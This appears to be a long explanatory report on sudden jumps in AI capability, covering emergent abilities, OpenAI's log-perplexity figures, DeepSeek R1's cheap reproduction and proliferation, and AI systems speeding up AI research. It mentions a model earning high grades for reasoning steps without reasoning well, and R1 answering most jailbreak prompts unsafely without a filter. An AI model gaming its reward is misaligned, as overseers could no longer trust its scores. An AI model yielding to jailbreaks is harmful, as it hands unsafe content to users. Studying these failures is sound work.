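The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't fix them. If a model with 95 per cent reliability catches and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 1 per cent of steps end in an uncorrected error, and its success rate on the long task again rises to 37 per cent. Reasoning training encourages this kind of checking, so a new method can produce the same jump without making any step more reliable. But if the model can never do one of the 100 steps, its success rate stays at zero however good it gets at the other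 99.

### Whether the abruptness is real

Researchers call abilities "emergent" when they are missing in smaller models but present in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some of this emergence comes from the choice of metric. Gradual improvement looks like a sudden jump when a test gives credit only for perfect answers, but it often looks smooth when the test gives partial credit.

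If a model gets each of the three digits in a sum right or wrong independently, the addition success rates of 8 and 80 per cent correspond to getting 43 and 93 per cent of individual digits right. A tenfold increase in correct sums is then roughly a doubling in correct digits. The two models also differ 13-fold in size, with no model tested in between. One with 50 billion parameters would probably have scored somewhere in the middle, making the rise look less abrupt.

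Even on this argument, the change is just as sudden for users. A sum with 43 per cent of its digits right is useless to an accountant, and someone trying to break into a computer network either gets in or doesn't. But a developer who tracks partial success may see an ability coming while complete success is still close to zero. This only works for abilities the developer has thought to track.

Others have objected to putting so much weight on smooth curves. In a LessWrong discussion of Schaeffer's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, a commenter quoted the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued that GPT-3 mattered for reasons unrelated to how well it predicted the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. People cared that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and they could not have predicted this from its Penn Treebank score.

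### OpenAI's figures

For years the debate relied on small or old models, because leading companies did not publish their pretraining results. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published log-perplexity figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a part of its codebase that it keeps out of training. Pachocki matched several of the figures to abilities that appeared at about the same time.

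| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability per token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The gains look small in the column of probabilities, but they multiply over long passages, as reliability does over long tasks. When the loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, a typical 10-token passage becomes about 4.5 times as likely under the model, and a 100-token passage about 3 million times as likely.

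Pachocki wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7, but he does not know what they will be and said OpenAI may not be testing for them. He concluded from this that AI could bring a similar rush of discoveries to pretraining research as soon as 2027 and that developers should agree on common limits.

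He identified these thresholds after seeing what the models could do, and it would be easy to match three scores to abilities for any number that moves steadily in one direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart. This supports Pachocki's claim that abilities come as a surprise, but it also means that the next window, at 0.68 to 0.7, is closer to an informed hunch than a forecast.

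The chart also shows progress speeding up sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Their fit excludes the most advanced model, which OpenAI had not released. Getting from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.7 window would take about three years at the old rate and four and a half to six months at the new one.

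OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only to a smaller extent to automation. The chart plots the scores against dates, so it cannot separate these causes. Raschka would like to see the same models plotted against the compute used to train them. If the scores fell in line with compute, the change would mostly come from larger training runs, which outsiders can partly anticipate from orders for chips. If the scores fell faster, the change would come from better methods or data, and outsiders would have had little warning.

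### Doubts about the measure

Pachocki listed four weaknesses of log-perplexity. It is hard to compare between companies, it does not correspond to any task people care about, it misses advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Critics have added others, some of which are relevant to whether the sudden fall in 2026 was real.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI trends, suspects that the chart's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz relayed the concern in his response to Pachocki. He doubts that Ord is right but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI has acknowledged that the test set is small.

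The choice of test text could create an artifact. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, its models would predict code better without necessarily improving at anything else. Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks for this reason, whereas OpenAI's chart compares errors on one fixed text. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 for a similar reason, since their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. But the mix of training data has probably changed since GPT-3.5 as well.

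Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, cause another problem because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose a model's total error on a file is 225. Its log-perplexity is 0.90 if the tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens and 0.98 if it splits the file into 230 longer ones, though the model predicts the file equally well in both cases. The difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, the chart understates progress after GPT-4. That would not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

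Microsoft has shown that companies can solve the tokenizer problem by cooperating. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make the comparison because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test set. For other companies, Suleyman suggested bits per byte, which divides the total error by the length of the file. The file in the example scores 0.32 bits per byte with either tokenizer.

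A company could also distort its score on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, whose negative logarithm is infinite, so it would get the worst possible score. An auditor would easily catch that trick but would find it harder to judge a company that had started training for something other than predicting the next token.

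Even an honest perplexity score can favour a less accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that when a model becomes more confident, its accuracy has to rise enough to match, or its perplexity gets worse. Suppose one model picks the right token 8 times out of 10, giving it a probability of 0.9, and gives the right token a probability of 0.3 when it picks wrongly. Its log-perplexity is about 0.33. Another model picks the right token 9 times out of 10, with a probability of 0.95, but gives the right token only 0.01 in the remaining case. It is more accurate, but its log-perplexity is worse, at about 0.51.

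The lowest possible score is unknown, so the size of each fall is hard to interpret. The minimum is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.6, the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third. If it were 0.3, the two falls would remove about 12 and 13 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the minimum. If so, a chart of the scores would level off just as the models' abilities began to change fastest.

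Mowshowitz raised the most important objection to Pachocki's thresholds. He accepts that the mathematical results arrived when OpenAI upgraded to a model scoring about 0.76, but points out that this does not mean the lower score caused them. AI models tend to improve on every measure over time, so any two measures will move together. Pachocki does not report a direct test, which would give two base models with different scores the same later training and compare their mathematics.

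The record before 2026 gives reason to take the objection seriously. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception and scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The arrival of reasoning models, the best-documented step in recent years, hardly appears on the chart because writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower a base model's log-perplexity.

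The steep fall has also not brought equally steep gains in every kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI to show that, between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks the models could finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark implied. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and one step that a model cannot do can hold up a long task.

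Pachocki's account is still a plausible description of how the two stages of training combine. Later training can only reinforce what a model sometimes gets right, and a better base model gets more things right to begin with. On that view, a lower score matters because it increases what later training can develop, which would explain why abilities don't closely match the score.

### What more frequent releases would reveal

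Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI released new models often, but its base models hardly improved. Customers saw plenty of progress, but it came from training done after pretraining. They gained almost no experience with large improvements in pretraining, and when one came, it happened quickly.

Even releasing a model every two months would not have kept the steps small. Each step would be about 0.004 in log-perplexity at the old rate and 0.026 at the new one. To keep its steps at the old size, a company would have to release a new base model about every nine days. At the new rate, a two-month step is larger than the whole window from 0.70 to 0.68, so one release could be above the window and the next below it.

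Smaller steps might still reveal a new ability earlier, while it works only occasionally. Suppose reliability per step in the 100-step task rises steadily from 95 to 99 per cent over a year. With annual releases, users would see success on the whole task jump from 0.6 to 37 per cent. With releases every three months, they would see 0.6, 1.7, 4.8, 13 and 37 per cent. The last jump, from 13 to 37 per cent, would still be large, but people would have had six months' notice from a model that succeeded about once in 20 attempts.

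Who gets that notice depends on how many people try the task and who tracks the results. A team of testers that attempts it 20 times at the start of the year has an 89 per cent chance of seeing no success. If a thousand customers try it once each, about six succeed, but those six may not realise they have seen anything unusual. The developer is best placed to notice, because it can look across all the attempts.

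A developer can track abilities it already knows to look for without releasing anything, by saving versions of a model throughout training and testing each one. This gives more closely spaced measurements than any release schedule. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, so its staff saw the change at about 0.76 as it happened, as one solution after another appeared in a single Slack thread. The public found out when OpenAI published the proofs, and did not have access to the model.

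Releases are more useful for finding abilities that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues argued that whole areas of a model's competence can stay unknown until someone happens to give it the right input. They cited AI Dungeon. Its makers had tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found ways to make it discuss anything. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI may not be testing for the next set of abilities. That is a good reason to let more people try each model, though customers could use any dangerous ability as soon as they discovered it.

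Outsiders who can study only released models may misjudge the pace of progress as well as the abilities. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses METR's study of Anthropic, which included models the company had not released. From the public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. With the internal models included, the data showed progress speeding up.

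Publishing log-perplexity gives outsiders some of this information without a release. OpenAI's chart includes a model that customers could not use, so they could see that the next base model was well ahead of the current one. Nobody can yet work out a model's abilities from its score, so the public can see from such a chart how much the base model has improved but can only guess what it can now do.

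## Rivals who reproduce a capability cheaply: DeepSeek and after

A capability can suddenly spread to far more people even when the world's best model has not improved. One company may sell access to a new ability for months, through a service it can monitor and switch off, until a rival reproduces the ability cheaply in an open-weight model. After that, no company can withdraw the ability. AI policy researchers call this spread proliferation.

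The best-known case is R1, an open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, about a month after OpenAI released the full version of o1. R1 did about as well as o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, at less than $6 million. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17 per cent.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

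DeepSeek described the base model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 per cent, for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips. Several design choices kept the cost down:

- For each token, V3 scores its "experts", the parts of the network it can choose between, and uses the best few. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips wait while others are overloaded. Developers usually penalise this imbalance during training, which makes the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score, lowering it whenever the expert gets too much work and raising it when the expert gets too little.
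- A Transformer that is writing an answer has to keep a record of every earlier token in memory. V3 compresses these records, which makes the model much cheaper to run.
- During training, V3 predicts the token after next as well as the next one, so it learns more from the same text.
- Most of the calculations use 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Such short numbers cover a narrow range, and one extreme value can ruin the precision of all the others. DeepSeek therefore scales the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result.
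- Splitting the experts across many machines meant that chips needed about as much time to exchange data as to calculate. DeepSeek rearranged the work so that the two happen at once.

Few of these ideas were new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture of experts back to a Google translation model from 2020 and to the open-weight model Mixtral in January 2024, when DeepSeek also published its own version. DeepSeek then tried out both that version and the compressed memory in V2, the predecessor of V3. Anyone who had followed the company's papers through 2024 could have predicted most of V3's design.

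### What the published costs leave out

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of similar ability, took 30.84 million on a faster chip, the H100. Most of this 11-fold gap probably comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about 11 times as many as V3 uses, and both models trained on a similar amount of text.

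DeepSeek calculated its costs by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It first disclosed the cost of the reasoning stage in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
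| R1-Zero, the first reasoning model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Worked solutions for further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Many people compared the wrong costs. R1's reasoning stage cost $294,000, on top of the roughly $6 million for its base model, V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A newcomer could not have built R1 for $294,000 without a base model as good as V3.

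The $5.576 million figure for V3 covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The R1 figure likewise leaves out trials on smaller models, some of which failed.

DeepSeek's total budget was much larger than the cost of V3's final training run. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites reports he could not confirm that the company had about 50,000 H100-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. That many chips could complete V3's final run in a little over two days. Amodei guesses that the largest American developers had only two or three times as many chips, and concludes that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from theirs.

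DeepSeek's papers show how cheaply a well-equipped company can carry out a training run once it knows what to do, but they provide much less evidence about what a small group could achieve with $6 million.

### R1 and its smaller copies

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reasoning training raised the share of problems V3 solved on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The output of this first version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so the researchers used further rounds of training to produce R1.

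They then distilled the ability into six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on about 800,000 worked solutions and answers, mostly written by an intermediate version of R1. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on AIME, on the science test GPQA Diamond, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
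|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| o1 | undisclosed | 79.2 | 75.7 | 63.4 |

The smallest model could run on an ordinary laptop. It beat the best non-reasoning models of a few months earlier at competition mathematics but was far behind them in science and programming. The 32-billion-parameter version kept most of R1's ability in all three areas.

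The worked solutions came to about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03 per cent of the text V3 was trained on. At, say, $10 per million tokens, buying that much text from a developer would cost an outsider about $43,000.

### Whether it was a jump

R1 did not raise the internal frontier. It roughly matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming but scored lower on GPQA Diamond. It answered 30 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly, compared with 47 per cent for o1. OpenAI released the stronger o3 about three months later.

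Amodei argued that V3 was not a jump in cost either. He estimated that costs fall fourfold each year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should have cost three or four times less to train. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two in training cost, so it would have been on trend at eight times cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic "a few $10M's" to train. Unless it cost more than about $45 million, V3 was less than eight times cheaper. Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and said what was new was that a Chinese company had reached it first.

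Amodei had reasons to play down the result, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. His conclusion also depends on comparing V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3, and V3's saving over that model was 11-fold. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, a saving that large should take about 21 months, which puts V3 some 16 months ahead of trend. But Llama was unusually expensive to train for its level of ability, so this comparison overstates V3's lead. Epoch AI, which estimated V3's training compute at about a tenth of that of comparable models, also saw the model as one example of a long and well-documented trend.

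Amodei has the stronger argument about cost, but the change in who had the capability was more abrupt. Before R1, Alibaba's open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50 per cent of the AIME problems. R1 solved 80 per cent, so on this test open-weight models went from 29 points behind o1 to level with it in a single release.

Beliefs changed even more suddenly, and they lagged behind the evidence. DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost in December, a month before Nvidia's shares fell. Amodei thought investors should have noticed then, because V3 was the real innovation and R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done. He suspected that R1 got so much attention because it was the first model to show users its reasoning. He also found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling, since cheaper training does not make chips less useful. News of possible American tariffs on chips may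 explain part of the fall, though Apple's shares rose that day, and such tariffs should have hurt Apple too.

Two years of frequent releases by American companies had not prepared investors for a cheap Chinese rival. People had learned from those releases what the models could do, but not how many companies could build them.

### Proliferation by default

Jesse Hoogland, an AI safety researcher, drew a more worrying lesson from R1. He pointed out that many plans for governing AI assume that only a few organisations will be able to afford the computing power to build very powerful systems. He took R1 as a sign that the world was heading for "proliferation by default". Developers could squeeze advanced abilities into small models that run on ordinary hardware, which would make chip restrictions much less effective. He accepted that training the original model still took industrial amounts of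 compute.

DeepSeek's results support him in mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a wide margin. They support him less elsewhere, since the same model was well behind Claude in science. Critics replied that the method depends on checkable answers and may not carry over to general ability. But one of them warned that if a company finds a way to generate good training data for general ability, other developers may be able to copy that ability just as cheaply.

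Another reply was that whoever has the most chips gains the most even when everyone has the same model, because they can run more copies and let each one work for longer. This is true of competition between large companies and states, but it is less reassuring about misuse, where one copy may be enough.

Safeguards also change when a model becomes downloadable. DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to get round its safety training. Without the company's external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86 per cent of them. With the filter, it gave unsafe answers to 4 per cent and refused most of the rest. DeepSeek's own service includes the filter, but people who run the model themselves have no filter unless they add one, which DeepSeek advised developers to do.

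This undercuts Mowshowitz's argument for gradual release, which depends on the developer still being able to switch the model off. People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025. DeepSeek could learn a lot from those users, but it couldn't withdraw the model if they found something alarming.

### How one company's release helps another

Rivals can train on a released model's outputs or learn from it that a result is possible. DeepSeek tested the value of training on outputs with two copies of a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without worked solutions to imitate. The other was trained to imitate worked solutions from R1. The first solved 47 per cent of the AIME mathematics problems. The second solved 72.6 per cent and also did better in science and programming. DeepSeek concluded that this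 imitation, called distillation, was more effective for small models and took less computing power, but that going beyond the best existing models may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI tried to close this route by hiding o1's reasoning, the most useful text for training a rival, and showing users only the final answer. Alibaba's preview and R1 still followed within about four months of o1-preview.

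Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of American models. Amodei took no position on those reports. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately using text from OpenAI's models in pretraining, but disclosed that some of the web pages they had collected contained many answers written by those models. V3 may therefore have learned from them indirectly. This kind of distillation requires neither an OpenAI account nor an intention to copy, and it gets easier as AI writes more of the web.

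Two facts suggest that DeepSeek did not need o1's outputs to discover the method. The text used to train V3 ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, so it cannot contain o1's answers. The researchers also repeated their reinforcement learning on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. The model then solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's standard version and 9.3 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o.

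This is good evidence that the method works without a reasoning model to copy. It does not show what went into R1 itself, because DeepSeek published the model's parameters but not its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its algorithms. He added that it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

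The knowledge that a result is possible is harder to measure, and a developer cannot hide it after releasing a model. After o1-preview, every developer knew that reasoning training was worth the computing power. Amodei thought that any company with a strong base model could afford to do the same, but only until the leaders spent more.

DeepSeek was already close to building a model like R1. It had described R1's reinforcement learning algorithm in 2024, and V3 was nearly finished. It might have built such a model that year without OpenAI's example. The example probably saved it time, but there is no way to tell how much.

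DeepSeek then gave its own rivals far more help than OpenAI had given it. The R1 paper describes the rewards, training stages and settings. It also lists failed experiments, which other companies can now skip. In one, DeepSeek graded each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, but this was hard to do reliably, and the model could get high grades without reasoning well.

### Cheaper training and larger budgets

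Investors who sold Nvidia shares seem to have thought that if companies can train good models with a tenth of the compute, they will buy fewer chips. If they were right, reproducing capabilities with less compute would slow the growth of the largest training runs and leave less room for sudden jumps at the frontier.

Epoch AI argued that more efficient algorithms were more likely to increase spending on compute than to reduce it. Over the previous decade, algorithms became several times more efficient each year, and spending on compute for AI still rose more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI's explanation was that better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a better model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them, especially where AI can replace other things they pay for, such as labour.

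The effect on the frontier depends largely on whether the method still works at the largest scale. Distillation mostly widens access, but V3's compressed memory and load balancing should also improve the largest models, which gives leading companies a reason to spend more. If a company tripled its efficiency using methods from a rival's paper and kept its training budget the same, it would gain about four months of progress at the frontier, by the conversion used earlier for efficiency gains.

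Amodei wrote that companies spend any savings on smarter models, and that American developers would soon apply any of DeepSeek's methods they had not already discovered. But if the leading companies already knew most of those methods, V3 raised the frontier very little.

Epoch AI did not assume that spending on AI would always rise. In energy markets, greater efficiency usually lowers total consumption. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of the economy in 2000, then fell as a share once most people had the computers they needed. Spending on AI could follow the same path if the technology stalls at the level of a good chatbot. But if companies expect AI to automate a large share of human work, they have good reason to keep spending.

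A follower's efficiency breakthrough can cause two jumps. Cheap models improve at once, and the best models may improve some months later, when richer companies adopt the method. The follower decides when to publish, regardless of the leaders' release schedules.

### What a slower cadence would change

Rivals have stayed close, and Amodei's prediction that the leaders would soon pull away has not obviously come true. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. At 15 points a year on the Capabilities Index, a four-month lag is 5 points and a seven-month lag is nearly 9.

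These figures compare released models, so they understate how far open-weight models are behind the best unreleased ones. Benchmarks may also understate the gap, because a model distilled from a stronger one can match its scores but be less capable at messier work.

Such a lag gives society a short period when a new ability is available only through services that companies can monitor and withdraw. A slower release could lengthen or shorten that period, depending on how rivals catch up. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and rivals need four months to match it with an open-weight model.

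| | Open-weight match arrives | Months available only through a monitored service |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases in January | May | 4 |
| Company releases in April; rivals start from its release | August | 4 |
| Company releases in April; rivals progress independently | May | 1 |

The public could use o1-preview on OpenAI's servers for about four months before DeepSeek released R1. If rivals needed OpenAI's release to reproduce the ability, delaying it by three months would have given everyone three more months before the ability spread. If they didn't, the delay would have used up most of the time outsiders had to study the ability under supervision, which is a good argument for gradual release.

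R1 seems to fall between the two cases. DeepSeek already had the algorithm and the base model, but it probably learned from o1-preview where to focus its effort. Companies that mainly distil are much closer to the dependent case, and less frequent releases would hold them back more. If a company releases its best model once a year, the model available to imitators is on average six months behind the company's best internal model. With releases every two months, the average lag is one month.

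But distillers can train on the outputs of the best model on the market. If one company slows down while its competitors carry on, distillers lose only the difference between its model and the next best one, which is often small. The public loses the same thing when a company withholds a model.

A company can also hinder distillation without slowing its releases, by hiding the model's reasoning, limiting how much text each customer can buy, and looking for accounts that send many similar questions. These measures make copying harder, but a determined rival can spread its purchases over many accounts and collect answers that ordinary users post online, which the company can't control.

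Slower releases would not affect a rival's own research, the papers it has already read, or the chips it already owns. A company that releases slowly also cannot stop a competitor from publishing a model's parameters the day training ends.

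## AI systems that speed up AI research, and proposals to limit training

A company can put a new model to work on its own research the day training ends, months before any customer uses it. The model writes code, runs experiments and suggests changes to the training method. Researchers use the successful changes to train the next model, which is a better research assistant. In the extreme case, which AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their successors without human help. This all happens inside the company, so its best internal model can improve suddenly no matter how often the company releases models.

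### When the loop speeds up

The feedback loop speeds up only if each improvement allows enough extra research to make the next one faster. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. If they double algorithmic efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much research. If each doubling requires less than twice as much research as the one before, it takes less time. If each requires more than twice as much, because the easier discoveries have already been made, it takes longer.

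Ho, of Epoch AI, measures this by the returns to research, r. When the total research effort to date doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes six months.

| Returns to research (r) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
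|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

At r = 1.5, doubling times shrink so fast that an endless series of doublings would fit into about 29 months. In practice, chips, data or ideas would run out first. But the process could still look like a jump from outside, even without a single large discovery.

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that these estimates assume efficiency triples each year. Ho guesses that it grows tenfold, which would raise the estimates several times over. But some of the gains counted as researchers' progress came from running a few old inventions at larger scale, and correcting for that lowers the estimates. Ho concluded that a runaway loop was less likely than he had thought, but he still gave roughly a 15 per cent chance that automated research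 would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.

### Waiting for experiments

An AI system can propose a new training method in seconds, but someone has to train models to find out whether it works. Suppose a research project takes 20 days, with 11 spent writing code and studying results and 9 spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times faster, the project takes just under 10 days, so research goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would take 9 days.

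The same limit makes it harder for the loop to speed up. In a simple model where research labour and experiments count equally and the company adds no chips, doubling the number of AI researchers increases research output by only about 41 per cent. The loop then speeds up only if r is above 2. With r at 1.5, each doubling would take about 12 per cent longer than the one before, whereas without the limit it would take 21 per cent less time.

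METR tested AI agents working on their own on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents started with a record-holding program from March 2026, which trained the model in about 85 seconds, and tried to make it faster. Agents running on GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 mistook random variation in the results for progress, while agents running on the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. But METR estimated that a human would have achieved more for the same money once the budget passed a threshold of at most about $3,000. METR put the human cost of a 1 per cent improvement at roughly $2,500, so the agents were cheaper than humans only for about the first 1 per cent of improvement.

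Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks this was partly because the agents had constant access to a cluster and probably used it wastefully. The contest also involves a tiny model, and METR did not test people and agents working together, which may be much more productive. Companies have since released stronger models. The result is still a useful check on larger claims, because the contest is public and has a clear score.

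Ho suggests that AI researchers might get around the compute limit by finding methods that help a great deal without larger training runs, or by mainly improving data and writing better problems for reinforcement learning. He suspects that methods of the first kind are hard to find, because otherwise people would have found them already.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Nearly all the evidence on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research comes from the companies developing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) contains the most detailed figures. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI estimated that agents working without human intervention finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per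 cent.

Success varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports 35 per cent for launching one. They succeeded at only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing software to run finished models. These differences matter for the loop because researchers need every step to produce a better model, and people still have to do the ones agents fail at.

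OpenAI warned that some of the improvement in agents' success rate may reflect changes in which tasks its researchers delegate to them. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. If researchers delegate harder tasks over time, the rate understates how much the agents have improved.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the ideas behind recent models, which bears more directly on whether AI systems are starting to drive their own improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.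 Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

The results of this help are harder to see. The Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's figure for the whole field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is 17 per cent higher, a small difference beside the 11-fold increase since May in the hours that agents work for each researcher. Either the extra hours add little, or their effect has yet to reach finished models.

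Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to determine who had led it. Also in September, Cunningham and others judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, and Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

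These claims are compatible. AI systems can do much of the work and make research a good deal faster without starting a runaway process, provided r is below 1. Progress then moves to a higher speed and stops accelerating.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Two months later, METR reached a more worrying conclusion than Anthropic had. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

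The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

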